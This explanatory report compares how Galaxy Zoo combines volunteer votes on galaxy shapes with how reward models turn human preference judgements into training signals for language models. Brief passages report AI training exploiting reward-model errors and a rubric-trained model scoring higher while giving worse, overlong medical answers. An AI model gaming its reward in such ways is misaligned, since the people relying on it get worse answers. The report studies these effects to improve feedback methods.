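# Galaxy Zoo's method of combining volunteer votes, and whether it can turn human feedback into training signals for AI

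## What Galaxy Zoo does, what a reward model does, and the argument for joining them

Galaxy Zoo is an astronomy project in which volunteers from the public look at images of galaxies on a website and answer simple questions about them. Several dozen people usually answer for each image, and the project's astronomers combine their answers into a measurement of the galaxy's shape. The project opened on 11 July 2007 and still runs. Its team has since trained neural networks to predict the volunteers' answers, and those networks have measured millions of galaxies that no volunteer has classified.

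AI developers also collect human judgements in bulk and train networks to predict them. Annotators judge the outputs of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The network trained to predict their judgements, called a reward model, then scores the language model's outputs as it is trained further. The judgements are noisy and annotators disagree, a problem Galaxy Zoo has worked on for almost twenty years. How much of its method would also work on these annotators' judgements?

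### Why astronomers turned to volunteers

Most large galaxies are either spirals, which are rotating disks with arms, or ellipticals, which are smooth and rounded. Astronomers record a galaxy's shape because it reflects how the galaxy grew. A central bulge in a disk, for example, probably means that the galaxy has merged with others. For most of the twentieth century, single astronomers or small teams sorted galaxies by eye. Then the Sloan Digital Sky Survey photographed about a quarter of the sky, and Galaxy Zoo drew a sample of 893,212 objects from it. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) reports that the largest detailed catalogue made by experts covered 14,034 galaxies. Kevin Schawinski, then a doctoral student at Oxford, inspected 50,000 Sloan galaxies himself, but that sample has only basic classifications and amounts to about 5.5 per cent of the survey (Lintott, Schawinski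 and colleagues, 2010, *Galaxy Zoo 1*).

A computer could quickly sort galaxies by colour, since most ellipticals are red and most spirals are blue, but it would misclassify the exceptions, which astronomers particularly wanted to study. These exceptions exist because colour depends on which stars a galaxy contains, while shape depends on how those stars move. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, give a measure of what is lost by not sorting by eye. Of the ellipticals that Schawinski's team had picked by eye, 18 per cent showed signs of star formation, compared with only 5 per cent in an earlier sample that other astronomers had picked by measured properties. Existing neural networks typically took colour and similar properties as input, so they had the same weakness, and nobody could easily predict where they would go wrong.

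Schawinski and his Oxford colleague Chris Lintott decided to put the images on the internet. Fortson, Masters and colleagues (2011) recount in *Galaxy Zoo* the estimate behind the decision. An existing project, Stardust@Home, had about 20,000 volunteers looking for the tracks of interstellar dust. If a quarter as many people each classified one galaxy a day, making 5,000 classifications daily, every galaxy in the sample would be classified five times within three years. The site received about 8 million classifications in its first ten days, roughly 160 times the assumed rate. By April 2008, more than 100,000 volunteers had together given each image an average of 38 classifications.

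The team deliberately kept the entry requirements low. Newcomers read a short tutorial and had to classify more than 11 of 15 sample galaxies correctly. They then chose one of six buttons for each image: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral, merger, or "star or don't know".

### From one image to a catalogue of millions

Galaxy Zoo 2 began in 2009 as a campaign, which is one run of the project with a fixed set of images and questions. The website shows volunteers a picture of a galaxy and asks whether it is smooth or has features or a disk. Each answer is a vote, and an answer's share of the votes on a question is its vote fraction. A sample label in *Galaxy Zoo Evo* (Walmsley, Bamford and colleagues, 2025) has 30 votes for "smooth" and 10 for "features or disk", so the vote fractions are 0.75 and 0.25. The next question depends on the answer. The website asks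 volunteers who chose "smooth" how round the galaxy is, and asks those who chose "features or disk" whether it could be a disk seen from the side. After the voting ends, the astronomers recalculate the fractions, giving less weight to volunteers who usually disagree with the consensus (consistency weighting). They then adjust for distance, which they measure by redshift, the stretching of the galaxy's light. A distant galaxy looks small and faint, and its spiral arms may not show, so volunteers tend to call it smooth whatever its real shape. Correcting the vote fractions for something that should not have influenced the answer is called debiasing. The corrected fractions go into the catalogue. The image and its unadjusted vote counts can also be used to train a neural network to predict vote fractions for images that nobody has classified.

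The project's early papers used simple cut-offs. A galaxy entered the "clean" sample if at least 80 per cent of its votes agreed on its type, and the "superclean" sample if at least 95 per cent did. For some purposes, these cut-offs excluded too many galaxies. Astronomers studying colliding galaxies found that every galaxy with at least 40 per cent of its votes for "merger" really was a merger. Lintott and colleagues therefore published the full vote fractions in the 2010 catalogue and let users choose their own thresholds.

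Galaxy Zoo Evo, a dataset that Walmsley and colleagues released in December 2025, combines the later campaigns. It contains 104 million votes by 334,000 logged-in volunteers on 823,000 images. It leaves out the original campaign, which collected more than 40 million classifications, because that campaign had only one question.

| Campaign | Began | Source of images | Galaxies | Logged-in volunteers | Votes |
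|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo 2 | 2009 | Sloan telescope, New Mexico | 209,000 | 84,000 | 35.8 million |
| GZ Hubble | 2010 | Hubble Space Telescope | 96,000 | 88,000 | 17.6 million |
| GZ CANDELS | 2012 | Hubble Space Telescope | 48,000 | 45,000 | 5.2 million |
| GZ UKIDSS | 2013 | UK Infrared Telescope | 71,000 | 25,000 | 9.5 million |
| GZ DESI | 2015 | mainly the Blanco Telescope, Chile | 399,000 | 125,000 | 39.1 million |

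The volunteer column adds up to more than 334,000 because some people took part in several campaigns. Most campaigns collected answers from about 40 people per galaxy, but about half of the galaxies in GZ DESI had only about five people answer.

Even crowds of this size are too small for newer surveys. Volunteers needed four and a half years to classify some 400,000 images from part of the DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys, which together contain 8.7 million galaxies. The Galaxy Zoo team estimated that collecting 40 classifications for every galaxy at that pace would take about 200 years, a figure repeated in *Deep learning from the crowd* (Sucar, del Burgo and Serrano-Pérez, 2026). *Galaxy Zoo DESI* (Walmsley, Géron and colleagues, 2023) instead used neural networks trained on volunteer votes to measure 8.67 million galaxies. Other astronomers now rely on the results. For example, *Galaxy-SMBH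 co-evolution in 2,435 DESI disk galaxies* (2026), a study of how black holes grow along with the galaxies around them, used the predicted vote fractions to pick out disks. Surveys are still growing, with some 900 million galaxies in the November 2026 data from the European space telescope Euclid, according to Euclid UK's *UK astronomers help Euclid capture our sharpest ever panoramas of the Universe*.

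The networks have not replaced the volunteers. In July, NASA (2026) reported that Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Galaxy Zoo, had reached 1 billion classifications across all its projects. In October, Sanderson (2026) announced a new task in *Show Off Your Art Skills in Galaxy Zoo*. Volunteers look at 1,000 candidate galaxies and draw any shells they see. Shells are structures that hold information about a galaxy's history.

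### How people's choices train a language model

A large language model begins as a network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but its answers may still be unhelpful or misleading. Developers usually then train it on good answers that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains why this isn't enough. Good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses their comparisons.

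In this report, an annotator is anyone who supplies a judgement, whether a Galaxy Zoo volunteer or a person rating AI outputs. Preference data is a collection of records in which an annotator saw a prompt and two responses and picked the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In it, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and the latest sources are worth checking. The annotator preferred the reply that named Ramaphosa.

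Developers often build the reward model from an existing language model. They remove its final layer, which outputs words, and put in a layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response. The preference data contain no scores, only winners and losers, so training needs some rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

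P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 1.1 more than B. Then e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.33, or 0.75. The formula therefore predicts that about 30 of 40 annotators would choose A, the same split as for the galaxy above. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 1.1 and 0 give the same probability as 101.1 and 100, and a score has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula, by maximising the average logarithm of those probabilities.

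The language model then generates responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and an algorithm changes the language model slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that increases as the language model moves away from its starting point, because otherwise the training may end in responses that exploit errors in the reward model. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, fits the language model directly to the preference data without a separate reward model, but still assumes the Bradley–Terry formula.

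People no longer make all of these judgements. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI evaluator chooses between the two responses to produce the preference data. More recently, Liu and colleagues report, Chen and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark medical answers as correct or not. According to the survey, training on AI judges' choices can match training on human ones at far lower cost for tasks such as summarising and dialogue, but the judges' biases can distort the result, so many developers keep some human supervision. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without judges, because a program can check the final answer or run the code and return a 1 or a 0. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used rewards of this kind for its R1 model in 2025. No such program exists for helpfulness or tone, so Liu and colleagues regard automatic checks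 as a complement to human feedback rather than a replacement.

### The argument for transfer

In both Galaxy Zoo and RLHF, many people make quick judgements, a network learns to predict them, and the network is then used on items people have not judged. But a typical preference record has only one label for a pair of responses, whereas a galaxy in Galaxy Zoo would have about 40 votes. The predictions are also used differently. Galaxy Zoo's fill a catalogue for astronomers, while a reward model's scores become the objective for training another system.

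There seems to be no published proposal to apply the whole of Galaxy Zoo's method to preference data, so the case for doing it has to draw on two separate literatures. In outline, developers would put simple questions about the same AI outputs to many annotators and keep the full split of the votes. They would give inconsistent annotators less weight and correct for whatever sways most people in the same direction, which might be the length of an answer. The reward model would then learn to predict the split. A developer who wanted only one part of this, such as the weighting, could get by on fewer assumptions, but the whole transfer depends on eight:

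1. **The judgement splits into questions that untrained people can answer.** Galaxy Zoo 2 never asks anyone for a galaxy's complete classification. The equivalent for an AI output would be to replace "which response is better?" with narrower questions, such as whether a response contains an error.

2. **Developers can collect enough independent votes.** Annotators must not influence one another, and there must be enough of them on each item to keep sampling noise small, that is, the error in a vote fraction that comes from asking only a limited number of people.

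3. **Developers can identify unreliable annotators from the votes.** They would have no answer key. A person's record of agreement with everyone else would have to be evidence enough.

4. **Developers can measure and remove shared biases.** A shared bias is an error that most annotators make in the same direction, as when volunteers call distant spirals smooth. Extra votes only repeat it.

5. **A network can learn the spread of votes.** "Smooth" wins by 30 votes to 10 and also by 21 to 19. The network has to predict the difference between those two cases as well as the winner.

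6. **There is a right answer for the votes to approach.** A galaxy has spiral arms or lacks them whatever the volunteers think. This premise assumes that the quality of an AI output is likewise a matter of ground truth, a correct answer that someone could establish independently of the votes.

7. **One label can stand for people who disagree.** Some annotators differ because one of them has made a mistake, others because they want different things from an AI system. A single figure has to represent them all.

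8. **The trained model stays accurate when developers use it.** Training against a reward model changes the responses that the language model produces, and the reward model must go on scoring them correctly, including responses unlike any that the annotators saw.

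## Splitting one judgement into simple questions

An astronomer who calls a galaxy "a barred spiral with a small bulge" makes several judgements at once. Galaxy Zoo 2 asks volunteers to make these judgements one at a time. Splitting AI feedback in the same way also requires a method for combining the answers into one score, which astronomers have mostly not needed.

### A barred spiral in eight questions

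Willett and colleagues call the branching questions of Galaxy Zoo 2 a decision tree. It has 11 questions, with 37 possible answers between them. Suppose that a volunteer sees a spiral galaxy with a bar, which is a straight band of stars across its centre. If she notices everything, she answers eight of the questions:

| Question | Answers on offer | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the galaxy smooth, with no sign of a disk? | smooth; features or disk; star or artifact | features or disk |
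| Could it be a disk seen from the side? | yes; no | no |
| Is there a bar? | yes; no | yes |
| Are there spiral arms? | yes; no | yes |
| How tightly wound are the arms? | tight; medium; loose | medium |
| How many arms are there? | 1; 2; 3; 4; more than four; can't tell | 2 |
| How prominent is the central bulge? | no bulge; just noticeable; obvious; dominant | just noticeable |
| Is there anything odd? | yes; no | no |

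She never sees the other three questions. The one about roundness follows "smooth", and the one about the shape of the bulge is only for volunteers who think they are looking at a disk from the side. The remaining question follows a "yes" to "anything odd?" and has seven answers, including "ring" and "merger". Across the whole campaign, volunteers answered about 3.6 questions per galaxy, because many galaxies are smooth and the smooth branch is short. ("Star or artifact" ends the questions at once, and a few volunteers used it to skip ahead.)

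The tree branches only where the next question would otherwise make no sense. For example, volunteers who say they are seeing a disk from the side aren't asked to count its arms, because the arms can't be counted from that angle. Both answers to the bar question lead to the spiral arm question, since a galaxy can have arms with or without a bar.

### Questions about appearance

The original Galaxy Zoo had a button for "elliptical", but since Galaxy Zoo 2 the first question has used "smooth" instead. Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues (2021) explain in *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* that someone with little or no knowledge of astrophysics should be able to answer every question, so the questions are mostly about how a galaxy looks. Calling a galaxy elliptical is a claim about what kind of object it is, and the image may not show that. A volunteer who calls a distant spiral smooth has still described the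 image correctly, and the astronomers can allow for the distance later.

The team has not kept to this perfectly. The answer "features or disk" names a kind of object, and "merger" requires a volunteer to decide what is happening between two galaxies. Galaxies that appear side by side may be at very different distances, and Willett and colleagues warn that volunteers tend to call such pairs mergers. In 2017 the team reworded a later version of the merger question so that volunteers could report a "major disturbance" or a "minor disturbance", which are closer to plain description. The team made this change two months into the voting, so 6,722 galaxies that volunteers had already finished have no answers to the new version.

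AI feedback needs the same distinction. An annotator can see whether a response gives a source for a claim, but can't tell from the text alone whether the response is honest, because that depends on what the model had reason to believe.

### What a bar fraction measures

Suppose 40 volunteers look at one galaxy. Twenty-five of them choose "features or disk", and 15 of those 25 say it is not a disk seen from the side. Only these 15 are asked whether the galaxy has a bar. If 9 of them vote "yes", the bar fraction is 9/15, or 0.60.

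It would be a mistake to read this as "60 per cent of volunteers saw a bar". Nine out of 40 reported one, which is 22.5 per cent. Another 6 looked for a bar and found none, and the website never asked the remaining 25. The bar fraction is conditional, meaning that it covers only people who had already answered "features or disk" and "not edge-on". Multiplying the fractions along the path gives the share of all volunteers:

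25/40 × 15/25 × 9/15 = 9/40 = 0.225

This arrangement keeps irrelevant votes out. If the website had asked everyone about the bar, the 15 people who did not choose "features or disk" would presumably have voted "no", and a barred galaxy in a blurry image would have looked unbarred in the results. However, the arrangement also leaves a smaller and less typical group of voters. Each vote on the bar question moves the fraction by almost 0.07, compared with 0.025 on the first question. The 15 people who reach the bar question may also be the best at spotting faint details, or the most likely to imagine them.

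Willett and colleagues therefore set conditions for using the answers to deeper questions. For reliable bar measurements, they recommend using only galaxies with at least 20 votes on the bar question, a "features or disk" fraction above 0.430 and a "not edge-on" fraction above 0.715. The galaxy in the example fails because it has only 15 votes on the bar question and a "not edge-on" fraction of 15/25, or 0.60. It would pass looser thresholds of ten votes and fractions of 0.227 and 0.519.

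The same would happen if a developer asked annotators whether a response makes any factual claims, and then asked only those who said "yes" whether the claims are right. An accuracy fraction of 0.60 would mean little without the share of annotators who thought the response made factual claims.

### Two answers or three

In Galaxy Zoo 2, volunteers could answer the bar question only with "yes" or "no". Several studies found that galaxies with a "yes" vote fraction between 0.2 and 0.5 tended to have what experts called weak bars. Volunteers apparently disagreed about how strong a bar had to be to count. In 2017 the team changed the answers to "strong", "weak" and "no".

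To test the change, Walmsley and colleagues used Nair and Abraham's 2010 expert catalogue. Volunteers had already answered the yes/no question for 1,497 of its galaxies, using newer and deeper images. The team asked volunteers about the same galaxies again with the three answers, then excluded those that few people thought had any features, which left 807. The experts had found a bar in 220 of them. With the yes/no question, a majority of volunteers voted for a bar in 120 of the 220 (55 per cent). With three answers, counting "strong" and "weak" together, a majority did so in 184 (84 per cent).

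The images came from the same survey both times, so better photographs do not explain the rise. But the new list of answers may not be the only cause, because the project also replaced a tick and a cross with drawings of strong and weak bars and added new examples to its guide. And since two of the three answers now meant "bar", the count might have gone up for every galaxy, barred or not. However, Walmsley and colleagues report that the new votes separated barred from unbarred galaxies better than the old ones. False alarms are hard to count exactly, because the experts worked from shallower images and may have missed bars that the newer images show.

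64 more galaxies now counted as barred, although the galaxies themselves had not changed. The meaning of a bar fraction of 0.4 therefore depends on which answers the volunteers could choose from. Walmsley and colleagues note in *Galaxy Zoo Evo* that the project treats any change to a question as the start of a new campaign. For years the team also changed as little as possible to keep its catalogues comparable, though a neural network can now predict how volunteers would have answered a newer decision tree. In preference data, the meaning of "A is better" also depends on the available answers. An interface that offers only A and B will probably produce different labels from one that also offers "about equal".

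### Three ways to split the judgement of an AI output

Developers have split the overall verdict on a response by attribute, by rule and by sub-task.

Splitting by attribute means asking about the same few qualities, such as helpfulness or accuracy, for every response. It is the closest match to Galaxy Zoo, where the same questions come up for one galaxy after another. Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built in 2022, could support its responses with text from the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked annotators whether each such response was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. For the best version of Sparrow, annotators judged 78 per cent of the responses with evidence to be both plausible and supported by the evidence.

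Splitting by rule means asking whether a response meets one specific requirement, such as not offering financial advice. A checklist of such requirements is called a rubric, and developers often write a separate one for each prompt.

Splitting by sub-task is for work that is too long or too technical for anyone to judge whole. Amanda Askell described the idea in a 2018 talk about research at OpenAI. Nobody can easily say whether a large set of industrial robots is well organised, but a person can check whether one small action by one robot will have a certain result. If the big question breaks down into a tree of smaller ones, people only need to be able to check those at the lowest level. There might still be too many of these to check, so OpenAI was exploring debate, in which two AI systems argue about the big question and a human judge picks the winner. Each statement narrows the dispute,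 so the judge follows a single path down the tree.

Askell described a trial in which human debaters, one of whom had to lie, argued about a photograph of a dog that the judge could not see. The debaters could reveal only a single pixel, at the end. The judges did fairly well. For a harder debate, about quantum computing, there was too little data to be sure how well they did. Astronomers wrote the Galaxy Zoo tree once and used it for hundreds of thousands of galaxies, whereas a tree of sub-tasks fits only one question. Checking the lowest sub-tasks also helps only if the sub-tasks together make up the whole task.

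### One rule at a time

DeepMind's work on its Sparrow chatbot provides the best evidence here on how people, rather than AI judges, respond to narrower questions. DeepMind wrote 23 short rules that each made sense on their own. An annotator received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then recorded whether the chatbot had done so.

Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier model to find out whether narrow rules work better than a broad one. In about half, annotators tried to make the model break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful. Other annotators then judged the conversations against all the rules, with two people for each rule. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a conversation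 broke any of the specific rules, and 0.37 for whether it was harmful in general. The 95 per cent intervals do not quite overlap (0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46), and 0.53 still leaves a lot of disagreement.

Narrow rules also made the judgements easier for a network to learn. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, a network that was given the rules rated the first as riskier 85 per cent of the time. A network that had learned only a general category of "unsafe" did so 77 per cent of the time. With half the training data, the figures were 81 and 69 per cent.

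Specific rules cover only the problems their writers thought of, though. In at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at harm in general, annotators found harms that none of the specific rules covered. To catch what its specific questions miss, Galaxy Zoo asks everyone who thinks they are looking at a galaxy, "Is there anything odd?"

### Checklists written for each prompt

More recent work uses rubrics as rewards, and AI models often both write the questions and answer them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 requirements for each medical or scientific prompt, guided by a reference answer. A second model judged responses against these requirements, and its judgements became the reward for training a third.

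The researchers tested the results on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The trained model scored 23.9 per cent when the judge used in training only gave each response a mark out of ten, and 35.9 per cent when the judge also had a rubric. Some of the gain came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics, since a judge with a reference answer and no rubric produced a score of 31.7 per cent. But rubrics written without reference answers still produced 32.0 per cent, so the questions helped by themselves. They also helped small judge models more than large ones, which fits the argument for splitting, because a judge that cannot assess a whole response may still be able to answer narrow questions. These judges were language models, however, so the result is only indirect evidence about untrained people.

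They found that a fixed list of general requirements, such as being concise and containing correct information, worked less well than a list written for each prompt, because it missed what each prompt called for. This counts against copying Galaxy Zoo too closely. Galaxy Zoo can ask the same questions about every galaxy because galaxies come in a limited range of shapes, and its networks can learn to answer each question from a very large number of images. A requirement to recommend a certain dose of a certain drug may apply to only one prompt. A network could learn from such requirements only if it took each one as input together with the response, as Sparrow's network did with its rules.

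A developer can also ask too many questions. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several models each draft a rubric for the same prompt, and another model keeps only the items that most of them treat as necessary. Its instructions include a warning not to "over-decompose".

### Putting the answers back together

Narrow questions seem to work for AI responses too. Galaxy Zoo does not have to combine the answers into one score, so nobody has to weigh a bar against a spiral arm. Its catalogue gives a separate vote fraction for each of the 37 answers. An astronomer who studies bars can use the bar fraction and the few fractions it depends on, and ignore the others. The catalogue also gives each galaxy a short summary code, but Willett and colleagues advise against using it for quantitative work.

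Training a language model does require that kind of decision, because the algorithm has to make some responses more likely than others. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula, a weighted sum:

reward = (weight of item 1 × score on item 1) + (weight of item 2 × score on item 2) + …

The weights can decide the outcome. Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Each item has a label, such as "essential", and a number for its importance. In their experiments, they used the labels and chose a weight for each label by hand. The same items therefore have two sets of weights, the printed numbers and the hand-chosen ones, and both look sensible. Suppose 40 annotators judge two responses, A and B, and agree unanimously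 on every item.

| Item | Label | Rubric's number | Weight by label | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the formula for the full dose | essential | 5 | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | essential | 5 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem at first | important | 4 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | important | 3 | 0.7 | no | yes |
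| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | important | 3 | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Explains what one of the blood values means | optional | 2 | 0.3 | yes | no |
| **Total** | | | | **16 or 3.0** | **15 or 3.1** |

Response A wins by 16 to 15 with the rubric's own numbers, but B wins by 3.1 to 3.0 with the weights by label, which the actual experiments used. B wins under those weights even though it only shows its working and never tells the doctor how much to give. The rubric also has a seventh item, a penalty that neither response incurs. More votes could not settle which response is better, because the annotators agreed on everything. It is a further problem when annotators rank responses differently because they want different things.

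The formula for combining scores can also reverse a ranking, even when the weights stay the same. In one case from *MatrixReward* (2026), a weighted average put one response ahead of another by 0.670 to 0.623. With the same weights, a formula that compared each response with the best and worst results on every item put the other response ahead by 0.669 to 0.607. Sparrow's developers used two formulas. To choose among finished responses, they multiplied a preference score by the geometric mean of the rule scores. For training, they rescaled the preference score and the ordinary average of the rule scores, then added them. If a response scores 1 on 22 rules and 0.01 on another, which means it almost certainly broke that rule, the geometric mean is 0.82 and the ordinary average is 0.96. Neither formula comes close to disqualifying the response.

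*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal weights do not give every item equal influence either. The judge models in the study return a degree of confidence, and the score gap between responses that meet an item and those that do not varies by item. Suppose the gap is 10 points for accuracy, 10 for relevance and 30 for politeness. An accurate, relevant but rude response then gains 20 points, while a polite one that is wrong and irrelevant gains 30. In a test with one judge model, simple averaging ordered 99.00 per cent of pairs correctly when the uneven gaps favoured the better response, but only 86.44 per cent when they favoured the worse one. Rescaling every item to the same gap made the results worse, partly because it magnified the noise on items with small gaps. Vote fractions would probably have this problem too. An item on which good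 responses get 95 per cent of the votes and bad ones 5 per cent will move an average much more than one on which they get 60 and 40. Forty votes per item would at least allow developers to estimate the noise, which *RAR^2* (2026) tries to separate from real differences between responses.

A weighted sum also lets a response make up for failing an important item by passing several easy ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics in this way. Its score on detailed medical criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, based on physicians' criteria held out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The researchers then grouped the same items, without changing their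 wording, and gave credit for a group only if the response met every item in it. Appropriateness was then 34.9, so the sum had caused only part of the drop. Changing the weights did not help (25.3). The effect also depends on the subject, since a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points in writing tasks.

Other items should count only if an earlier one holds, as in the Galaxy Zoo tree. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a response should not get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. The more doubtful the earlier item is, the more the paper's method reduces the credit. For items that apply only in a certain context, it multiplies the two probabilities, as the bar example multiplied vote fractions. One of the models trained with this method averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for a weighted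 sum and 64.0 for a strict gate, which gives no credit once an earlier item has failed. A strict gate is risky with a single judge, because one wrong verdict removes all the credit that depends on it. Galaxy Zoo has a strict gate for each volunteer, but 40 volunteers do not all leave the path at the same question, so their combined votes give a graded result.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) avoids hand-set weights by treating the items like exam questions, which differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. It then estimates the level of quality that best explains a response's whole pattern of passes and failures. Models trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than models trained on a weighted sum. But the method assumes that all the items measure a single quality, so that a better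 response is more likely to pass each one. This is plausible for the steps of a chemistry answer but doubtful for helpfulness and caution, which can conflict.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall when the judge read the whole rubric and combined its items into a single mark. A developer could do the same with people by asking the narrow questions first and then asking which response is better. That would rank A and B without anyone choosing weights, but it would bring back the overall judgement that the narrow questions were supposed to replace. When Sparrow's developers trained the chatbot only on people's overall judgements of which response they preferred, people liked its responses much more, but it broke the rules more often.

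## How many people should judge each item

One person's answer is weak evidence of how others would answer, even when the question is narrow. The Galaxy Zoo team has usually relied on about 40 votes per galaxy, but has also spent years looking for ways to use fewer.

### What 40 votes can measure

In *Probabilistic Morphology through Bayesian CNNs and Active Learning*, Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2020) treat voting as a random draw. Suppose that a fraction p of all possible volunteers would call a certain galaxy smooth. Nobody can observe p directly. The website asks N people, k of them vote "smooth", and k/N is the estimate of p. If the website picks people at random and they answer independently, k behaves like the number of heads in N flips of a biased coin. The typical size of the sampling noise, called the standard error, is then

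√(p(1 − p)/N)

| Votes | Standard error if people are evenly split | Standard error if 90 per cent agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many votes, so getting from 0.08 to 0.04 would take 160 people.

Finding the more popular answer takes fewer votes than measuring what share of people would give it. If three quarters of people would say "smooth", the majority of five votes will be "smooth" 90 per cent of the time, and the majority of 25 almost always will be. But if only 55 per cent would say "smooth", the majority of 25 votes will still be for the other answer about 31 per cent of the time.

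The number of votes needed also depends on the question. For rough selections of galaxies, *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* suggests at least 5 votes to pick out disks, 10 for mergers, 20 for bars and 30 for the number of spiral arms. But few people reach the later questions in the decision tree, and most questions in Galaxy Zoo 2 received only about ten votes per galaxy.

The formula assumes that the votes are independent. If each pair of votes on an item has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because people saw each other's answers, then 40 votes are only as informative as about 8 independent ones. Votes could also be correlated if annotators all asked the same chatbot for advice. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2026), a study of streams of stars around galaxies, plans to combine many volunteers' drawings of each stream, on the stated assumption that the errors are roughly uncorrelated and not biased towards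 any particular kind of lookalike.

The second half of that assumption matters because extra votes do not remove a bias that the voters share. The standard error measures how far the sampled votes are likely to be from what the whole crowd would say, which may itself be wrong.

### An accidental test

The team accidentally tested the formula during GZ DESI, when someone uploaded 690 galaxies twice, two years apart, and volunteers classified the same images again. In *Galaxy Zoo Evo*, Walmsley and colleagues compared the two vote fractions for "featured" on the first question. For 90 per cent of the galaxies, the fractions differed by less than 0.2.

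Chance alone would produce nearly this much change. If each galaxy had about 40 votes both times, the difference between two fractions for an evenly split galaxy would have a standard error of √2 × 0.08, or about 0.11. Ninety per cent of such differences would be smaller than about 0.18. Walmsley and colleagues simulated every volunteer as a biased coin and found that the real changes were close to the simulated ones. So the votes were about as repeatable as 40 people's votes can be, at least on this question. The test could not reveal a shared bias, since both groups would have made the same mistake. A developer could run the same test deliberately by sending a few hundred old pairs of responses to new annotators.

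Other mistaken uploads left 387 galaxies with more than 75 votes each. The team treated the vote fractions for these galaxies as nearly exact, then discarded votes to see how quickly the error grew. On a typical question, the neural network's prediction was about as accurate as asking ten volunteers, which makes it hard to justify asking 40 about every galaxy.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

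One way to save votes is to stop asking about easy galaxies. Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Human and Machine Intelligence in Galaxy Morphology Classification Tasks*, tried this with a program called SWAP, which came from another Zooniverse project. They reduced the first Galaxy Zoo 2 question to two answers, "featured" and "not", and replayed the old votes through these steps:

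1. Every galaxy starts with a probability of 0.5 of being featured.
2. After each vote, SWAP updates the probability with Bayes' theorem. The size of the change depends on how well that volunteer did on galaxies that experts had already classified.
3. If the probability rises above 0.99, SWAP retires the galaxy as featured. If it falls below 0.004, SWAP retires it as not featured.
4. Otherwise the galaxy waits for another vote.

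The average volunteer in the study correctly identified 63 per cent of featured galaxies and 65 per cent of the others. When this volunteer votes "featured", the odds that the galaxy is featured rise by a factor of 0.63/0.35, or 1.8, because 35 per cent of the other galaxies would also have drawn that vote. A starting probability of 0.50 becomes 0.64 after one such vote and 0.76 after two. It takes eight in a row to pass 0.99. If volunteers were right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of galaxy, two would be enough.

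Using 92 days of votes, SWAP retired 226,124 galaxies. Galaxy Zoo 2 had collected at least 30 votes for only about 48,000 by then, so SWAP was 4.7 times as fast. Its labels matched the full Galaxy Zoo 2 majority vote for 95.7 per cent of the galaxies. SWAP needed a median of 9 votes per galaxy, while a fixed number of votes for every galaxy would have required 35 each to match about as well. In a simulation where every volunteer had the same average reliability, the median was 30, so much of the saving in votes came from estimating each volunteer's reliability.

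The full system, Galaxy Zoo Express, adds a simple machine classifier. Each night the classifier trains on the galaxies that SWAP has retired, using measurements such as how concentrated each galaxy's light is, and then retires those it classifies with high confidence. People and machine together classified 210,803 galaxies in 32 days, at least eight times the original rate, and matched the Galaxy Zoo 2 majority for 93.1 per cent of them.

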